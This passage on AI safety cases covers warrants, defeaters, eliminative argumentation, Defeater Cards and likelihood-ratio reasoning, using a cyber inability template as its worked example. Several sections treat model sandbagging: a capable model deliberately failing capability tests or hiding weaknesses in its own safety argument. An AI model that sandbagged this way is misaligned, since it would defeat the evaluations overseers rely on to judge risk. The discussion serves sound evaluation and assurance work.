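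Putting the warrants in a separate document makes the main argument easier to read, but a busy reader can more easily skip the doubts recorded there. *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (2024) points out that confidence in a conclusion depends on the justification for the step as well as on the premises, so a reviewer who has read only the main argument has seen only part of the case. Side-claims keep each warrant next to the step that needs it, which is safer for short arguments. For a case of several hundred pages, a separate document may well be worth the risk.

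### The cyber inability template

Goemans and colleagues, from the Centre for the Governance of AI and the AI Security Institute (AISI), wrote one of the most detailed AI safety arguments to date. It is a template that developers can fill in to argue that a model isn't capable enough to pose an unacceptable cyber risk. AISI calls it a proof of concept and says that a full safety case would also cover matters such as the developer's safety culture and staff training.

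The first step divides cyberattacks into conventional and novel ones. Its warrant is that these two kinds include every attack that matters. Goemans and colleagues call this logically true because the two are opposites, so they offer no evidence for it. But their definitions don't make the two opposites. A conventional attack uses techniques that are well understood and currently observed, while a novel attack uses AI in a way that is currently unknown. An attack using a technique that researchers have described but no criminal has used fits neither definition. The template could fix this by defining a novel attack as any attack that isn't conventional, but the example shows why even a warrant that looks true by definition is worth checking.

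For conventional attacks, the developer identifies risk models, each combining an attacker, a type of attack and a target. In the example that the template follows, the attacker is a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst, who has up to $1,000 and several weeks and wants to find and exploit weaknesses in the computers behind essential services. The developer claims that the model cannot raise such a person to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", someone with one to three years of professional experience.

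No developer can test every combination, so the template calls for testing at least the easiest ones, which require the least sophisticated abilities. The warrant is that the developer has found all the easy routes to serious harm, and that a model that can't help with those can't help with harder ones. The first part is difficult to establish because governments keep some methods of attack secret. The second assumes that the same tasks are easy for models and people, but a model could be poor at routine work and still be good at something people find hard. The template also counts help only if it raises an attacker to a higher level of skill. Help that lets an attacker reach ten times as many targets at the same level doesn't count, and Goemans and colleagues list this as a matter for further research.

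The developer then replaces the risk model with proxy tasks. The template uses "capture the flag" exercises, security puzzles in which the solver has to find a hidden piece of text, so a computer can mark the answers. The warrant is that if the model can't help a non-expert reach an apprentice's score on the puzzles, it can't help a non-expert perform at that level against real targets either. The template divides this into two claims, that the puzzles are suitable and that the pass mark is, and suggests supporting both with experiments and expert opinion. Goemans and colleagues concede that volunteers in an experiment may lack the motivation of real attackers and face different constraints.

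The choice of pass mark matters as much as the choice of puzzles. Suppose non-experts solve 15 out of 100 puzzles alone and 30 with the model's help, while apprentices solve 40. The claim holds because 30 is below 40, but the model has doubled the non-experts' score, so the developer still has to argue that this much help is acceptable.

Next, the developer chooses the test settings. It can have the model attempt the puzzles on its own, have a person guide the model through them, or give the model to volunteers and compare their results with those of people working without it. The warrant is that if real attackers could get dangerous help from the model, at least one of the chosen settings would reveal it. One setting is rarely enough, because a skilled user might build the model into an automated agent that performs better than the same user chatting with the model.

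The evidence for the last step is that the model scored below the pass mark in each setting, along with an independent review to rule out mistakes. The warrant is that the evaluators drew out as much of the model's ability as the attacker would. They may not have done so if they didn't try hard enough or if the model was sandbagging. How hard they have to try depends on the attacker, because a data analyst with $1,000 will get less out of a model than a government will. For the most capable attackers, Goemans and colleagues expect evaluators to give the model tools, search for the best prompts and train it on worked examples until further effort brings little improvement. Training on worked examples is also their main evidence against sandbagging, though in 2024 they thought the models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of it. They add that the training can fail to bring out an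 ability if the examples don't suit the model.

A low score therefore supports the top-level claim only if all of these warrants hold. More testing can strengthen the last one, but it doesn't support the claim that the developer has found all the easy risk models. Goemans and colleagues themselves suggest that uncertainty about completeness is perhaps the core challenge for safety cases of this kind.

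### Evidence attached directly to a claim

The template handles novel attacks differently, since nobody can write a test for an attack that nobody has thought of. Its claim that the model "poses no risk of novel cyberattacks" is supported by three kinds of evidence: the developer will watch for such attacks, will revise the safety case if it finds one, and can quickly take the model offline. Feakins and colleagues criticised this claim for resting on evidence with no argument connecting the two, which they say misses a core part of how a safety case works.

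Feakins and colleagues are right that the template has no argument step between the three kinds of evidence and the claim, although Goemans and colleagues explain in their prose why monitoring might help. As a complaint about notation, though, the objection is weaker than it sounds. Goal Structuring Notation allows evidence to sit directly beneath a goal, and Feakins and colleagues place it there in their own example. The template's text also describes no argument step in other places, such as between the test scores and the claim that the model scored below the pass mark. Little is missing in that case, because the claim hardly goes beyond the evidence.

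The claim about novel attacks goes a long way beyond its evidence, and writing out the missing argument shows how far:

1. The developer will detect any novel attack made with the model soon after it begins.
2. The developer will then take the model offline within a few days.
3. No novel attack can do unacceptable harm before that happens.
4. Therefore novel attacks made with the model pose no unacceptable risk.

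Nothing in the template supports the third premise, and Goemans and colleagues list as a doubt that harm might arrive faster than the developer can respond. They also acknowledge that a developer has strong incentives not to switch off its product, which casts doubt on the second premise. A developer that has released the model openly can't recall the copies. Even if all three premises were true, they would show only that the risk was acceptable, while the template's conclusion is that there is none. This part of the template also depends on what the developer will do, not on what the model is unable to do, so it isn't really an inability argument.

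Barrett and colleagues rebuilt this branch with hypothetical figures, including the seven-day limit on detection and shutdown and the $1 billion limit on losses in that time. For the evidence about taking the model offline, they added the warrant that the developer's tests of its emergency procedure were representative of real conditions. A reviewer can now ask whether staff would follow the procedure under pressure. The rebuilt branch is still not convincing, as Barrett and colleagues acknowledge, but its weak points are easy to find.

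### Where can the warrants stop?

If every step needs a warrant and every warrant needs support, it seems an author could never finish. Lewis Carroll raised a version of this problem in "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles" (1895). Achilles offers the Tortoise two premises: things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing. The Tortoise accepts both but asks why it should accept that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles adds a third premise, that if the first two are true then so is the conclusion. The Tortoise accepts this too, but again asks why it should accept the conclusion. Achilles adds a fourth premise, and the exchange continues in the same way without end.

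Philosophers usually conclude that people use rules of logic to reason from premises, and that adding a rule as another premise achieves nothing. An author can therefore stop stating warrants once only the basic rules of logic are left. If a reviewer accepts three sub-claims, and accepts that together they imply the top-level claim, but still won't accept the top-level claim, no further evidence will help.

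However, most warrants in a safety case are claims about the world, such as the claim that success at puzzles predicts success against real targets. These claims need support, which rests on further warrants. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest several points at which this chain of support can stop.

An author can stop arguing for a claim once people have judged the evidence strong enough to accept it, provided that the safety case records their judgement and reasons. An author can also rely on an established theory. If specialists have worked out what makes a testing process sound, and others have reviewed their work, each new safety case only has to show that the theory applies to its own tests. Car and aircraft manufacturers have standards that supply some of this reasoning. Barrett and colleagues noted in 2025 that advanced AI had no equivalent, so AI developers have to argue for much that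 an aircraft engineer could cite.

An author can also leave a warrant unsupported and say so. This is legitimate if the people responsible have examined the doubt, assessed the risk and decided to accept it. The doubt is then a residual doubt. Just labelling the warrant an assumption isn't enough. How much work an author should do on a doubt before accepting it depends on the stakes.

The cyber template assumes three warrants without evidence. The first is that all attacks are either conventional or novel, which better definitions would settle. The second is that a proxy task needs only suitable puzzles and a suitable pass mark. The third is that lack of effort and sandbagging are the only important reasons a test might miss an ability. The last two are claims about the world and could be false. A template can reasonably leave these warrants open, but a developer who copies them unchanged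 into a real safety case still has to justify them.

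## Defeaters

A defeater is a specific doubt that, if correct, removes or weakens the support for a claim. An arguer can record one in the rebuttal, the part of Toulmin's scheme that begins with "unless". In Assurance 2.0, a safety case is unfinished until its authors have dealt with every defeater they know about.

A conclusion is defeasible if new information can force people to give it up even though they keep all their premises. Someone who has seen many swans, all of them white, has reason to believe all swans are white. If she then sees a black one in Australia, she has to drop that belief, but she was still right that the earlier swans were white. The philosopher John Pollock, in *Defeasible Reasoning*, traces the idea to H. L. A. Hart, who introduced the word "defeasible" into the philosophy of law in 1948.

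### Rebutting, undercutting and undermining

Pollock distinguished two kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater gives a reason to think the conclusion is false, as a black swan does for the conclusion that all swans are white. An undercutting defeater gives a reason to think the premises don't support the conclusion, which may still be true. Suppose Herbert, an ornithologist, reports that not all swans are white, and then Simon, who is very reliable, reports that Herbert is incompetent. Simon's report removes the reason to believe Herbert, but it isn't evidence that all swans are white.

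Safety engineers add the undermining defeater, which is a reason to doubt the evidence itself. *Eliminative Induction* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2013) illustrates all three with the argument that Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird. If Tweety is a penguin, that rebuts the conclusion. If Tweety is too young to fly, that undercuts the step from "bird" to "can fly". If Tweety is a bat, that undermines the premise.

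A developer might claim that a filter blocks harmful biology requests, citing a test in which it blocked all 500 harmful requests that staff sent.

- A rebutting defeater: last week's records include a harmful biology request that the filter let through.
- An undercutting defeater: the developer built the filter using the same 500 requests. The filter did block them all, but this says little about how it will treat requests it has never met.
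- An undermining defeater: the program that marked the test counted every request that timed out as a block, so nobody knows how many requests the filter really blocked.

Each defeater requires a different response. For the rebutting one, the developer has to repair the filter or weaken the claim, perhaps to "blocks at least 99 in 100". The undercutting one requires a new test with fresh requests, and the undermining one may require only a correct count of the old results. A reviewer who reports only "concerns about the testing" doesn't tell the developer which of these to do. Only the rebutting defeater gives any reason to think that the filter fails, but the developer can't rely on the claim in any of the three cases, because the developer bears the burden of proof.

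Whether a doubt undermines or undercuts depends partly on how the evidence is worded. If the author wrote "the filter blocked 500 requests", the time-outs undermine the evidence, because the statement may be false. If the author wrote "the marking program reported 500 blocks", the statement is true, and the time-outs undercut the step from the report to what the filter did. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) deals with this by having authors write one claim for what the evidence measured and another for what it means. Stating clearly which claim, step or piece of evidence the doubt is about matters more than the label.

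### Counting the doubts that remain

Goodenough and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute based a method, eliminative argumentation, on defeaters. They outlined it in *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence* (2012). The method adapts Francis Bacon's 1620 proposal that scientists should establish a theory by refuting the reasons why it might be false. Goodenough's 2015 slides, *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, define confidence as "absence of doubt".

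An author using the method looks for counter-examples to each claim, reasons why each piece of evidence might be wrong, and conditions under which each warrant would fail. The author then replaces general doubts with more specific ones and eliminates each specific doubt with evidence or argument, or leaves it open. If the author has listed n specific doubts and eliminated i of them, Goodenough and colleagues write confidence in the claim as i|n, read "i out of n".

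Their worked example concerns a keypad on a medical device. The claim is that the markings on the keys are unambiguous. Experts reviewed the design and found no ambiguities, and the logs show no user errors. Goodenough and colleagues end up with six specific doubts:

- The experts may have reviewed a design that is no longer current.
- Their review process may have been deficient.
- The logs may be inaccurate.
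- There may have been too few trials to bring out every ambiguity.
- The users in the trials may have been untypical.
- The conditions of use may have been untypical.

They treat the first four doubts as eliminated and leave open the two about untypical users and conditions, so confidence in the claim is 4|6. They stress that this is not a fraction, so it doesn't mean the claim has a two in three chance of being true. A score of 6|6 would mean only that they had eliminated every doubt they had identified.

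Goodenough and colleagues hold that a successful test result counts only because of the doubts it eliminates. This view helps a reader assess a safety case by asking which doubt each piece of evidence removes. A developer who adds another 500 requests of the same type to its filter test has more evidence but may not have removed any more doubts. Bloomfield and colleagues prefer positive arguments, but they accept that looking for reasons a claim might be false helps counter confirmation bias. They also note that engineers have reported using the method successfully on real systems, including the machine protection system of the Large Hadron Collider at CERN.

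### Why 5 of 8 can mean two different things

A list of which doubts have been settled is much more useful than the number settled. Two developers testing similar filters could each settle five of the same eight doubts and still leave different ones open.

| Doubt | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| The test log may have small gaps | Settled | Open |
| A few of the 500 requests may be duplicates | Settled | Open |
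| Staff may have disagreed about a few borderline requests | Settled | Open |
| The marking program may have counted time-outs as blocks | Settled | Settled |
| Staff may have tested an old version of the filter | Settled | Settled |
| The developer may have built the filter with the test requests | Open | Settled |
| Real users may word their requests differently | Open | Settled |
| Some products may not use the filter at all | Open | Settled |

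Both developers can report 5|8, even though developer B's open doubts could change the result by a few requests and any one of developer A's could make the test almost worthless.

Developer A can also improve its score without doing any work. It could split the doubt about time-outs into three separate doubts about time-outs, network errors and empty replies. If the same check settles all three, 5|8 becomes 7|10. Graydon (2016), in *Defining Baconian Probability for Use in Assurance Argumentation*, quotes an example of this from a report by the Software Engineering Institute team. Two ways of listing the doubts gave 1|2 and 3|4 for the same claim and evidence. The team cautioned in the report that one doubt remained either way.

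An incomplete list of doubts does more damage. If developer A had never thought of its three open doubts, it would have reported 5|5, which the method counts as total confidence. A reviewer who then pointed them out would lower the score to 5|8, even though the filter would be no worse and everyone would know more about it. This gives a developer who wants a high score an incentive to stop looking for doubts early.

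Graydon traced the notation to the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, who used it differently. Cohen arranged tests in order, beginning with the factor most likely to expose a false hypothesis, and each test included all the earlier ones. His example was Karl von Frisch's research on whether bees can tell colours apart. Bees learned to return to sugar placed on blue card, but they might have been following the card's shape or smell, so von Frisch varied those too. For Cohen, 3|8 means that a hypothesis has passed the third test in the series, and therefore also the first two. A hypothesis at 4|8 has better support than one at 3|8, but nobody can say how much better. Goodenough and colleagues kept the notation without the ordering, so their count treats all doubts as equally serious.

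The team knew that doubts differ in importance. Their answer, which Graydon quotes, is that a developer should leave low-impact doubts off the list, just as it would leave out hazards that are extremely unlikely and would do little harm. This would help a great deal in the example, where removing the first three rows would give developer A 2|5 and developer B 5|5. But the result would then depend mostly on which doubts the developer chose to drop before counting. The team also advised practitioners to concentrate on how many doubts remain open, but this wouldn't separate the two developers in the table, since each has three.

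Graydon recommended that the team rename its measure and tell regulators and developers plainly that nobody has yet shown it to be valid. A reader of a safety case can go further and ignore the count if the developer supplies the list of open doubts. The reader still has to judge the evidence to rank those doubts by importance.

### Doubts about doubts

A defeater is itself a claim, so it may be wrong. Simon's remark about Herbert defeats a defeater, and Pollock says it should reinstate the belief that all swans are white. Longer chains of defeaters are harder to follow by intuition. The computer scientist Phan Minh Dung gave rules for evaluating them in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (1995). His method does not depend on what the arguments are about. It represents each argument as a point on a graph, with an arrow to each argument it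 attacks. A reader using the most cautious version of his rules proceeds as follows.

1. Accept every argument that no other argument attacks.
2. Reject every argument that an accepted argument attacks.
3. Accept any argument once you have rejected everything that attacks it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes, and leave the remaining arguments undecided.

Here are three arguments about the filter:

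- A: "The filter blocked all 500 test requests, so it blocks harmful biology requests."
- B: "An engineer says the developer built the filter with those 500 requests, so the test tells us little about new ones."
- C: "That engineer was looking at the records of a different filter, so we can't rely on what he says about this one."

Argument C attacks argument B, which attacks argument A. Nothing attacks C, so the reader accepts it and has to reject B. B was the only attack on A, so the reader also accepts A.

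Now suppose a reviewer adds D: "Both filters came from the same set of requests, so the engineer's records do apply." Nothing attacks D, so the reader accepts D and rejects C. C was the only argument attacking B, so the reader now accepts B and rejects A. One argument three steps away has reversed the conclusion about the filter. A reader who has seen a developer's answer to a criticism therefore needs to know whether the critic had a chance to reply.

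The rules can also leave a question undecided. In Pollock's example, someone in a windowless room hears from Jones that it is raining and from Smith that it isn't, and both are reliable. Each argument attacks the other, so the reader can't accept either at step 1, and the procedure can't continue. Pollock advises forming no belief about whether it is raining. If two equally good experts disagree about a claim in a safety case, the developer can't use the claim until there is a reason to favor one expert's view.

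Pollock's own rules give the same result for simple chains. As Koons (2025) summarises them in *Supplement to Defeasible Reasoning*, a conclusion is undefeated if everything it directly rests on is undefeated and everything that attacks it is defeated.

Assurance 2.0 is stricter than Dung's rules. Bloomfield and colleagues classify each claim as true, false or unsupported. A doubt that nobody has investigated makes the claim it challenges unsupported, along with every claim above that one, up to the top-level claim. Under their detailed rules, the claim recovers only when someone shows that the doubt is false. Argument C removes the engineer's testimony but doesn't show this, because the developer may still have built the filter with the test requests. So A survives under Dung's rules but stays unsupported in Assurance 2.0 until someone compares the two sets of requests and finds no overlap.

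Bloomfield and colleagues give the example of an electric light. An electrician argues that a new light is all right because its bulb, switch and wiring are. Someone objects that this covers only the present, and that any of the three might soon fail. The electrician shows that the bulb is an LED and will last for years. Nobody has checked how long the switch or the wiring will last, so the objection is neither true nor false, and the claim that the light is all right remains unsupported. They advise rewriting the argument to cover the future as well.

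The stricter rule suits safety cases, because discrediting a critic doesn't meet the developer's burden of proof. But it lets anyone delay a case by raising a doubt about it, so people have to judge which doubts deserve investigation.

### When may the search stop?

Anyone can keep raising doubts forever. Goodenough and colleagues admit that this disturbs most people when they first encounter it. They answer that, in practice, people stop when a claim is so obvious that no further doubt about it would be credible.

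The standard in Assurance 2.0 is that a justified conclusion should be indefeasible, meaning that no credible remaining doubt would change it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) approach this goal by examining logical soundness, probabilities, arguments against the case, and the risks that remain.

But nobody can know that the list of doubts is complete, because a doubt that nobody has thought of does not appear in the document. A claim that the reviewers thought of everything would need its own support, and they could have missed doubts about that claim too. A European naturalist in 1600 could have examined thousands of swans and still been wrong to conclude that all swans are white, even though he had found no credible reason to doubt it.

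Bloomfield and colleagues concede that hazard analysis can never be declared perfect, and that even an indefeasible case may therefore deserve less than total confidence. The best defence of the indefeasibility standard is that it requires only that no credible doubt remain after a diligent search. Nobody could check that no doubt exists anywhere, but a reviewer can examine how people searched and judge whether any remaining doubt is credible.

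That defence is reasonable, but it weakens the claim considerably. "Indefeasible" sounds as if nothing could overturn the conclusion, when on this reading it means only that competent people looked hard and don't expect anything to. The standard also depends on how well they judge which doubts are credible. Aircraft engineers can base that judgement on decades of accident reports. Developers of advanced AI have far less experience to draw on, so a doubt that seems far-fetched to them may deserve more attention than a similar one would in aviation.

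The defence also depends on the search for defeaters, and Assurance 2.0 is less complete on this point than its vocabulary suggests. Bloomfield and Rushby call for a "systematic search for defeaters", and *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* mentions searching by means of counterclaims and counter-cases, which are arguments against the safety case. But the 2024 report on defeaters leaves search methods to a separate document. The software for Assurance 2.0 also treats each argument step as sound until somebody attaches a defeater to it. On the diagram, a step that survived a month of criticism can therefore look the same as one that nobody has questioned, although authors still have to write a justification for every step.

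A developer can roughly estimate how many defeaters a search has missed. Suppose two reviewers look for defeaters separately. The first finds 12, the second finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's 12. If she found about half of all the defeaters, her 10 imply a total of about 20. Together the reviewers found 16, so about 4 are still missing. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake, by counting how many marked fish they catch again. The estimate is reliable only if the reviewers work independently and every defeater is equally easy to find. Neither is likely, since reviewers with similar training overlook similar things, so the real total is probably higher. Still, if two long lists share only one or two defeaters, that is a clear sign that the search stopped too soon.

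If the search finds a defeater that holds, the developer has to change the argument, and perhaps the system, or accept the defeater as a residual doubt if the risk is small enough. The second option is easy to abuse. Barrett and colleagues found such a defeater in their hypothetical cyber safety case, in the evidence for the claim that monitoring detects every novel cyberattack within one day. To try out the method, they assumed that the remaining doubt was minor because it was about how quickly the developer would detect an attack, not whether it would. That assumption would be hard to defend in a real safety case, since the claim is about speed. They also point out that Assurance 2.0 leaves practitioners to set thresholds that suit the system and its risks. A reader should therefore check who accepted each residual doubt and what reason they gave.

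### Defeater Cards

Reviewers can judge whether a search for defeaters was diligent only if somebody kept a record of it. Engineers disagree about whether that record belongs in the finished safety case. Bloomfield and coauthors quote a colleague, Shankar, who holds that an assurance argument is "a brief, not a debate". They reply that evaluators may want to see whether the developer considered the same doubts they have, and their software lets the user show or hide the old defeaters. Showing them is better for an outside reader, because a list of serious objections and how the developer dealt with them is much stronger evidence of a search than a statement that one took place.

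In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) propose a standard form for documenting defeaters. They surveyed 46 papers, mostly on safety cases and defeaters, and drew up 16 criteria for documenting a defeater well. The criteria include recording who found the defeater, what assumptions it rests on, how serious it is, and what risk remains after the fix. The card groups the criteria under what, why, who, when, where and how. Gohar and colleagues complain that several defeaters in the literature amount to "Unless it doesn't work", and they designed the card to make people explain how the failure would happen.

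One of the two case studies concerns a drone that flies out of its pilot's sight. The claim is that the drone reliably detects all nearby hazards in the air. The drone combines signals from radar, cameras and radio, and the argument assumes that several sensors are more reliable than one. The defeater is that the sensors sometimes disagree, for instance because of radar clutter or because something partly hides the object. The system then switches back and forth between "avoid" and "ignore". According to the card, this led to late evasive manoeuvres on two of eight test flights. The fix, which some drones can't use, is to stop the camera from pointing too near the sun.

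Listing the problem and the fix together makes a mismatch easy to spot. Keeping the camera away from the sun deals with glare, which the card lists as a trigger, but does nothing about radar clutter. The card also records that the drone may still miss other aircraft, and it marks the defeater as open. A reviewer would have struggled to notice any of this if the safety case had contained only a box reading "unless the sensors disagree".

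The other case study is about a program that runs on DNA molecules. Gohar and colleagues have published twelve more cards for seven systems. They haven't yet tested whether reviewers with cards find more problems than reviewers without them, so there is evidence that people can fill in the cards, but not that the cards make anything safer. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) sorts defeaters from published safety cases into types and could serve as a checklist, but it also leaves tests with users to future work.

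Gohar and colleagues also warn of "defeater hacking", in which a developer leaves out awkward defeaters or adds many minor ones to make the case look robust. A well-designed form can't prevent this, because a developer can fill it in as carefully for 50 trivial doubts as for one serious doubt. Gohar and colleagues suggest criteria for completeness, automatic searches of logs and past failures, and third-party assessment. Third-party assessment looks the most promising, since outsiders have less reason to leave out awkward defeaters. The outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's argument about Gemini, for example, wrote up defeaters of their own.

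### Language models that search for defeaters

Finding defeaters takes expertise, imagination and a lot of time, so researchers have tried using language models for part of the work. *CoDefeater* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2024) proposes an automated process and tests it on two systems. The language models found defeaters that analysts already knew about, as well as plausible ones the analysts had not foreseen. The paper describes these results as initial and presents the tool as support for safety analysts, not a replacement.

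*Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) describes an attempt to generate defeaters for cases written in eliminative argumentation notation. *SmartGSN* (2024) lists three teams that had used language models to identify defeaters, and presents an online tool that partly automates the management of safety cases. Language models have improved a lot since then, so these early results probably understate what they can now find.

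Since 2024, research on language models has expanded from having them suggest doubts to having them judge whole arguments. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Yu and colleagues on language models as reviewers of safety cases, and a 2025 NASA report in which Graydon and Lehman examined proposals to have language models write or assess safety cases. Gohar and colleagues suggest that completed cards could give a language model the context it needs for this work. They also want each card to name any automated tool that contributed to it, because language models have biases from their training that reviewers should know about.

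A model that lists plausible new defeaters is a useful assistant, but the list doesn't show when the search can stop. To decide that, a developer needs to know how many serious defeaters the model misses, and a long list may even make the omissions harder to notice. It is also risky to use the model that the safety case is about, or a closely related one, because a model that was sandbagging on its tests might also withhold weaknesses in the argument for its own safety.

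Researchers could measure how often a language model misses flaws by giving it old safety cases for systems that later failed and checking whether it finds the flaw that mattered. But the accident report may have been in the model's training data, so the model could repeat the answer without analyzing the safety case. A better test would be to plant 20 realistic flaws in an unpublished safety case and count how many the model finds. Researchers should give the same case to human reviewers, since a model that finds 12 of the 20 is far more useful if the humans missed most of those 12. They should also count false alarms, because someone has to investigate every flaw the model reports.

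## Weighing evidence and stating confidence

After a developer has dealt with the defeaters it knows about, a reviewer still has to decide how strongly the evidence supports the claim. A test result supports a claim if the result is more probable when the claim is true than when it is false. If a model would fail a test whether or not it had a dangerous capability, its failure is no evidence either way about the capability.

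The likelihood ratio measures this. Write C for the claim, E for the evidence, and P(E given C) for the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true. The ratio is:

P(E given C) / P(E given not-C)

A likelihood ratio above 1 supports the claim, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of 1 makes no difference. *Confidence Measures*, a set of slides on Assurance 2.0, lists the logarithm of this ratio under the name of the statistician I. J. Good. With logarithms, the scores for independent pieces of evidence are added instead of multiplied, and evidence that makes no difference scores zero.

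### How much a failed test shows

Let C be "the model lacks the capability" and E be "the model fails the tests". A model without the capability will nearly always fail, so we can take P(E given C) to be 0.95, which leaves some room for lucky guesses. Suppose the reviewer initially gives C a probability of 0.5. How confident the reviewer should be in C after seeing the model fail then depends on how often a model with the capability would fail.

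| | Capable models rarely fail | Capable models often fail |
|---|---|---|
| P(E given C) | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| P(E given not-C) | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Likelihood ratio | 9.5 | 1.9 |
| Logarithm (base 10) | 0.98 | 0.28 |
| Probability of C after the test | 0.90 | 0.66 |

To get the last row, the reviewer multiplies the starting odds by the ratio. A probability of 0.5 means odds of 1 to 1, so a ratio of 9.5 gives odds of 9.5 to 1, which is a probability of 9.5/10.5, or about 0.90.

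The two columns have the same model score and differ only in the reviewer's estimate of how a capable model would have done. A developer that reports the score without this estimate has left out half of the calculation.

Weak testing or sandbagging could raise that estimate from 10% to 50%. Suppose a capable model fails 10% of the time when it tries its best and always fails when it sandbags. The overall failure rate reaches 50% if there is a 44% chance that the model sandbags. Few people would put the chance that high for most models, but a much smaller chance still matters. A 5% chance lowers the ratio from 9.5 to about 6.6 and the reviewer's final probability from 0.90 to 0.87.

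A developer can try to measure how often capable models fail tests for a capability by giving the tests to several models known to have it, including some that the developer has trained to hide it. This is much better than guessing, although a model that learned on its own to hide the capability might behave differently from one trained to do so.

### Confident conclusions from weak evidence

A final probability can be high even when the evidence is weak. Suppose a reviewer is already 99% sure that a very small model can't design a weapon. The weak test in the right-hand column would raise this to 99.5%. That is higher than the 90% from the stronger test, but the reviewer had nearly all of that confidence before the test.

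Barrett and colleagues follow Assurance 2.0 in measuring how much the evidence changes the probability of the claim. They describe two simple measures. Keynes' measure is the logarithm of the ratio of the final probability to the starting one, and Eells' measure is the final probability minus the starting one. Crupi, Tentori and Gonzalez list eight alternatives.

These measures can disagree. If two reviewers start at 50% and 1%, the result of the stronger test, with a likelihood ratio of 9.5, moves them to about 90% and 9%. Eells's measure is larger for the first reviewer, whose probability rises by 40 percentage points, compared with 8 for the second. Keynes's measure is larger for the second, whose probability rises almost ninefold, while the first reviewer's less than doubles. The likelihood ratio is the same for both. That makes it the most useful of these measures for judging a safety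 case, because people who disagree about how dangerous a model is can still agree about how good the test was.

Barrett and colleagues suggest that experts look at several measures to understand the evidence better. A developer still has to explain why a particular score, such as 0.98, is enough, whichever measure it uses.

### Tests that share a cause of error

Developers often answer doubts about one test by running another. If the two tests are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply. Two tests with a ratio of 9.5 each have a combined ratio of about 90, which raises a reviewer's confidence from 50% to 98.9%.

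Now suppose a capable model has a 5% chance of sandbagging, which would make it fail both tests. Suppose also that a capable model still fails each test 10% of the time for all reasons combined, so each test alone still has a ratio of 9.5. The chance that a capable model fails both is now about 5.3% instead of 1%. The combined ratio is only 17, and the reviewer ends at 94.5%, with five times as much remaining doubt as independent tests would leave. A third test of the same kind would add nothing, because almost all the capable models that fail the first two are sandbagging and would fail the third as well.

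A single mundane fault can weaken many pieces of evidence at once. After engineers had issued one safety case, they found that a piece of test equipment had been out of calibration, which cast doubt on every test that had used it. The usual tree diagram can't show this because it doesn't link evidence on different branches. Similarly, if an AI developer runs ten tests with the same marking program or prompting method, a flaw in either could affect all ten results.

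A multi-legged argument supports one claim with two or more separate lines of evidence. In *The Use of Multilegged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims for Software-Based Systems* (2007), Bev Littlewood and David Wright built a probabilistic model of a two-legged argument about an idealized safety system, with one leg based on testing and the other on verifying the software. In one reasonably plausible example, adding the second leg cut the doubt to a third of what it had been, a much smaller reduction than multiplying the two doubts together would suggest.

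They also found that a second leg can sometimes lower confidence even when its evidence is entirely favourable. For example, a model that scores zero on a difficult chemistry test looks incapable. If it also scores zero on a test that most school pupils would pass, a reviewer may reasonably suspect that it is sandbagging or the marking program is broken, and then trust the first result less.

A second piece of evidence adds much only if it is unexpected given the first piece alone, but expected if the claim is also true. Barrett and colleagues apply this to a developer that watches for new types of cyberattack by monitoring criminals' chat groups and by sharing reports with companies' security teams. The second source adds most if it picks up attacks that the first misses.

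### How doubts add up

The last calculation covered alternative lines of support for one claim. In most safety cases, a claim also depends on several premises all being true, and each one adds some doubt.

If an argument is valid, its conclusion can be false only if at least one premise is false. The probability of that is at most the sum of each premise's probability of being false, so confidence in the conclusion is at least 1 minus that sum. With ten premises held at 0.95 confidence each, the sum is 10 × 0.05 = 0.5, so the argument guarantees a confidence of only 0.5 in its conclusion.

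The chance that all ten are true can be higher than this, depending on how the doubts are related:

- It is 0.50 if no two of the premises can be false together.
- It is about 0.60 if the premises are independent, since 0.95 multiplied by itself ten times is 0.599.
- It is 0.95 if the premises are all true or all false together.

A shared cause of error weakens an argument that rests on alternative lines of evidence, but it strengthens one that needs every premise to be true. If ten necessary premises could be false only because of the same fault, the reader has one risk to assess instead of ten. To judge whether a shared cause hurts an argument, a reader has to know whether the conclusion needs all of the supporting claims or only one of them.

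A reader can also use the sum of doubts to quickly check a developer's confidence. If a developer says it is 99% confident in a conclusion that rests on 40 premises, its confidence in each premise must average at least 99.975% to guarantee that figure. The reader can then pick the premise that looks weakest and ask whether anyone could be that sure of it.

### Barrett and colleagues' cyber argument

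Barrett and colleagues tried these calculations on their claim that a developer would detect a new type of cyberattack and take its system offline within seven days. The argument's seven elements are the three sub-claims, the side-claim about delays, and a side-claim for each of three pieces of evidence. The confidence figures are purely illustrative.

| | Confidence from the evidence | Confidence in its side-claim |
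|---|---|---|
| Monitoring detects new attacks within one day | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Staff revise the safety case within five days | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Staff take the system offline within one day | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| There are no delays between stages | (none) | 0.8 |

The seven doubts add up to 1.5. Subtracting that from 1 gives a negative number, which Barrett and colleagues round up to zero, so the sum of doubts guarantees no minimum confidence in the claim. Multiplying the seven confidence figures gives 0.17. None of the figures looks hopeless by itself, but a decision-maker would learn only that the claim might well be false.

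Barrett and colleagues then worked backwards from a target of 95% confidence in the seven-day claim. By either method, each of the seven elements would need about 99.3% confidence. They doubt that anyone could be that confident about claims such as whether executives would switch off a profitable product. The full safety case contains many more elements, so each would need even higher confidence, and 95% may not be enough for a catastrophic risk anyway.

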